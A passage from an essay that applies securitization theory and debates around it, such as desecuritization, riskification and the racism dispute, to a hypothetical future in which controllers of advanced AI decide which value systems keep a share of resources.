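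Threats are one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's main concerns about this kind of bargaining. A group could threaten to do something others find horrible unless they paid it not to. If threats worked, more people would make them, and some would carry them out to show they were serious. A future with a lot of trade could then lose much of its value to extortion.

It can be hard to tell a trade from a threat, as the case of the cruel group shows. Its members would torment outsiders even if nobody offered to pay them to stop, so they aren't bluffing, and paying them would look like one of Ord's exchanges. But others could then adopt cruel values, or pretend to, to get the same payment. It seems better to forbid torture first and let people bargain over what remains. That rule would exclude part of what the cruel group wants, so trade can replace most exclusion but probably not all of it.

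Trade also requires each side to have something to offer. Once controllers had taken everything from a group, its members would have little to bargain with, and the controllers would have little reason to negotiate.

### Four ways to stop treating something as a threat

Wæver prefers desecuritization in the long run, though he accepts that some dangers are bad enough to justify securitization. According to Hansen, Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization while looking for ways that dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe could change their societies without alarming the people in power. It isn't obvious how to desecuritize an issue deliberately, because, as Hansen points out, someone who announces "this is no longer a threat" is still discussing it in terms of threats. Floyd, by contrast, wants actors to announce the change if they can, end the measures at once, and repair some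 of the damage. Her approach seems better for people who have lost a share of the future, because they need to know that they can claim it back, even if the announcement reminds everyone of the old fear.

Hansen finds four forms of desecuritization in other scholars' case studies.

| Form | What happens | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilisation | The two sides accept each other's existence and lower the tension, but the conflict remains | Détente during the Cold War | It can help to keep bad regimes in power |
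| Replacement | People stop fearing one thing and start fearing another | Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran improved while northern Iraq became a security issue | Somebody else becomes the enemy |
| Rearticulation | A political settlement deals with the original grievance | Denmark and Germany settled their border after a 1920 referendum | Later politicians can revive the conflict |
| Silencing | The issue disappears from discussion | After Sierra Leone's civil war, officials treated female fighters as victims or camp followers | People lose attention or help that they need |

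Rearticulation would be the best outcome for an excluded value system. If people feared successionists because they might replace humanity without its consent, an enforceable rule about consent could remove that fear and let successionists have a share. Stabilisation would be less satisfying but may be more realistic, since each side could keep its defences while it learned whether the other respected the division.

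Some theorists who follow Carl Schmitt think replacement is inevitable, because a community needs an enemy to know what it is. Hansen doesn't regard this as settled, and mentions Wæver's idea that Europe could treat its own violent past as the thing to avoid. Organisations can also have an interest in replacement. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar in the symposium by Floyd and colleagues, argues that the institutions built to fight international terrorism now depend on the budgets and work the threat brings. Floyd suggests redirecting such institutions to another real danger, though she questions whether this would be morally acceptable. An agency that had spent ten years watching successionists might look for another group to watch.

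Silencing is especially dangerous when resources are being divided permanently. In Sierra Leone, male fighters received money and help to return to civilian life, while many women who had fought did not. Similarly, AI controllers could stop mentioning successionists and dissolve the office that had monitored them, but never return their share of the resources. Outsiders should therefore judge desecuritization by what the excluded people get back.

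### Managing risks without an enemy

Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) describes an alternative to securitization, "riskification", in which people deal with the conditions that make harm possible. As Floyd quotes him, it leads to lasting programmes that make the valued thing less vulnerable and better able to govern itself, rather than to securitization's exceptional measures against threatening outsiders. Corry writes about climate change, where there is often no enemy to defeat.

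Paul Roe makes a similar distinction in the symposium, using the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, which removes the threat. Homeowners can install fences and alarms, which manages the threat. Or the city can open youth centres that teach skills and help people find work, which may change the relationship between the burglars and their neighbours.

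In the hypothetical case, the coalition could inspect every large computer, whoever owned it, for suffering minds and make each settlement easier to defend. These measures would constrain the cruel group without naming it, and would also catch any coalition member who turned out to be cruel. They would be harder to use as a pretext for taking one group's share.

But risk management can restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and unlike a war, it has no natural end, because computers will always be able to run minds. Someone would need to limit what inspectors could look for, or the inspectors might start reporting people's opinions. Roe's third approach avoids some of these problems. People brought up to admire cruelty might lose interest in it if they had good lives and friends outside the group, though it would be reckless to rely on that alone.

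### Whose politics counts as normal

Desecuritization returns an issue to ordinary politics, which is an improvement only if ordinary politics treats people tolerably well. In *Is securitization theory racist?*, Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019) argue that the Copenhagen School hides the violence of ordinary politics. In their reading, the theory presents ordinary politics as civilised European dialogue and securitization as a possible return to a racially coded "state of nature", with Africa as the main example. They accuse the theory of putting order before justice and conclude that racist thought is part of its foundations.

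Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, reject the charge and say the article's evidence depends on serious errors. By their account, two of its three longest quotations come from a passage where they describe an opponent's position before distancing themselves from it. The third is by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, whom Wæver had quoted in an epigraph. They also say they often cited Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" as an example of securitization, not as a theory they accepted. They admit that one passage about identity in very large cities was badly worded. They think that the journal should retract the article and that calling so much scholarship racist weakens the word when people need it against actual racism.

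The dispute quickly spread beyond the four of them. Duck of Minerva's *It isn’t just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020) called the article's reading of the theory tendentious and raised concerns about what the charge meant for everyone else who uses the theory. The *Statement by the Department of International Relations, University of Sussex* objected to personal attacks on Howell and Richter-Montpetit and to pressure on journals to retract articles about race. Coleman (2021), in *Racism! What do you mean?*, argues that racism and colonialism go deeper in security studies than even Howell and Richter-Montpetit suggest.

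If Wæver and Buzan describe the quotations correctly, the case against their texts is much weaker, because readers can't learn their theory from a position they reject. But this doesn't answer the broader point about ordinary politics. For much of American history, ordinary law denied black citizens the vote and equal schools without anyone having to declare an emergency. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, had already argued that the theory has a related problem, because the warnings of people in mortal danger never become security issues if nobody listens.

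Jessica Wolfendale's contribution to the symposium shows that threat claims can also come from people with little power. She applies Floyd's conditions to Black Americans and argues that white supremacy is an objective existential threat to them and that legal reform has failed to remove it. She thinks a movement such as Black Lives Matter could be justified in taking some exceptional measures, though she does not call for violence. She worries that the success condition would rule out resistance by weak groups. Floyd replies that resistance needs only a better chance of success than the milder alternatives, even if it will probably fail.

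The same reasoning could apply to people whom AI controllers had excluded from all influence over the future. Their exclusion would threaten their autonomy, which Floyd counts as a basic need, so they might be justified in treating the controllers as the threat. They would also need somewhere to make that claim. If desecuritization returned them to ordinary politics run by a council of controllers on which they had no seat, it would mostly benefit the council.

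### Threat claims that create a new order

The Copenhagen School mostly describes securitization as a way to protect something that already exists. Holm and Dreyer, in *Transformative securitization* (2025), argue that it can also help people found a new political order. They draw on Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new. In the transformative form, ordinary people play a large part in making the threat claim. The process may be disruptive but can widen democracy, and it leads to lasting change in institutions or norms.

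Their examples are Danish and Norwegian responses to COVID-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change. Some of these responses strengthened the executive and left less room for debate. Climate politics fits their idea best, because citizens' movements have used the language of survival to demand long-term changes on behalf of future generations.

People could similarly claim that unchecked control over superintelligence by any small group threatens everyone, and demand institutions that give many value systems a secure share. The claim would use people's fear of being excluded to win support for those institutions. It would also be easier to justify under Floyd's conditions than a campaign against one set of beliefs, because the threat would be concentrated power, which many groups might abuse.

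Even with popular participation, such a movement could be unfair to unpopular people. A large majority might design a new order that left successionists out. If AI then enforced that order for centuries, the successionists would be no better off than if a few controllers had excluded them. They would need a part in writing the rules, or at least a share that the majority could not vote away.
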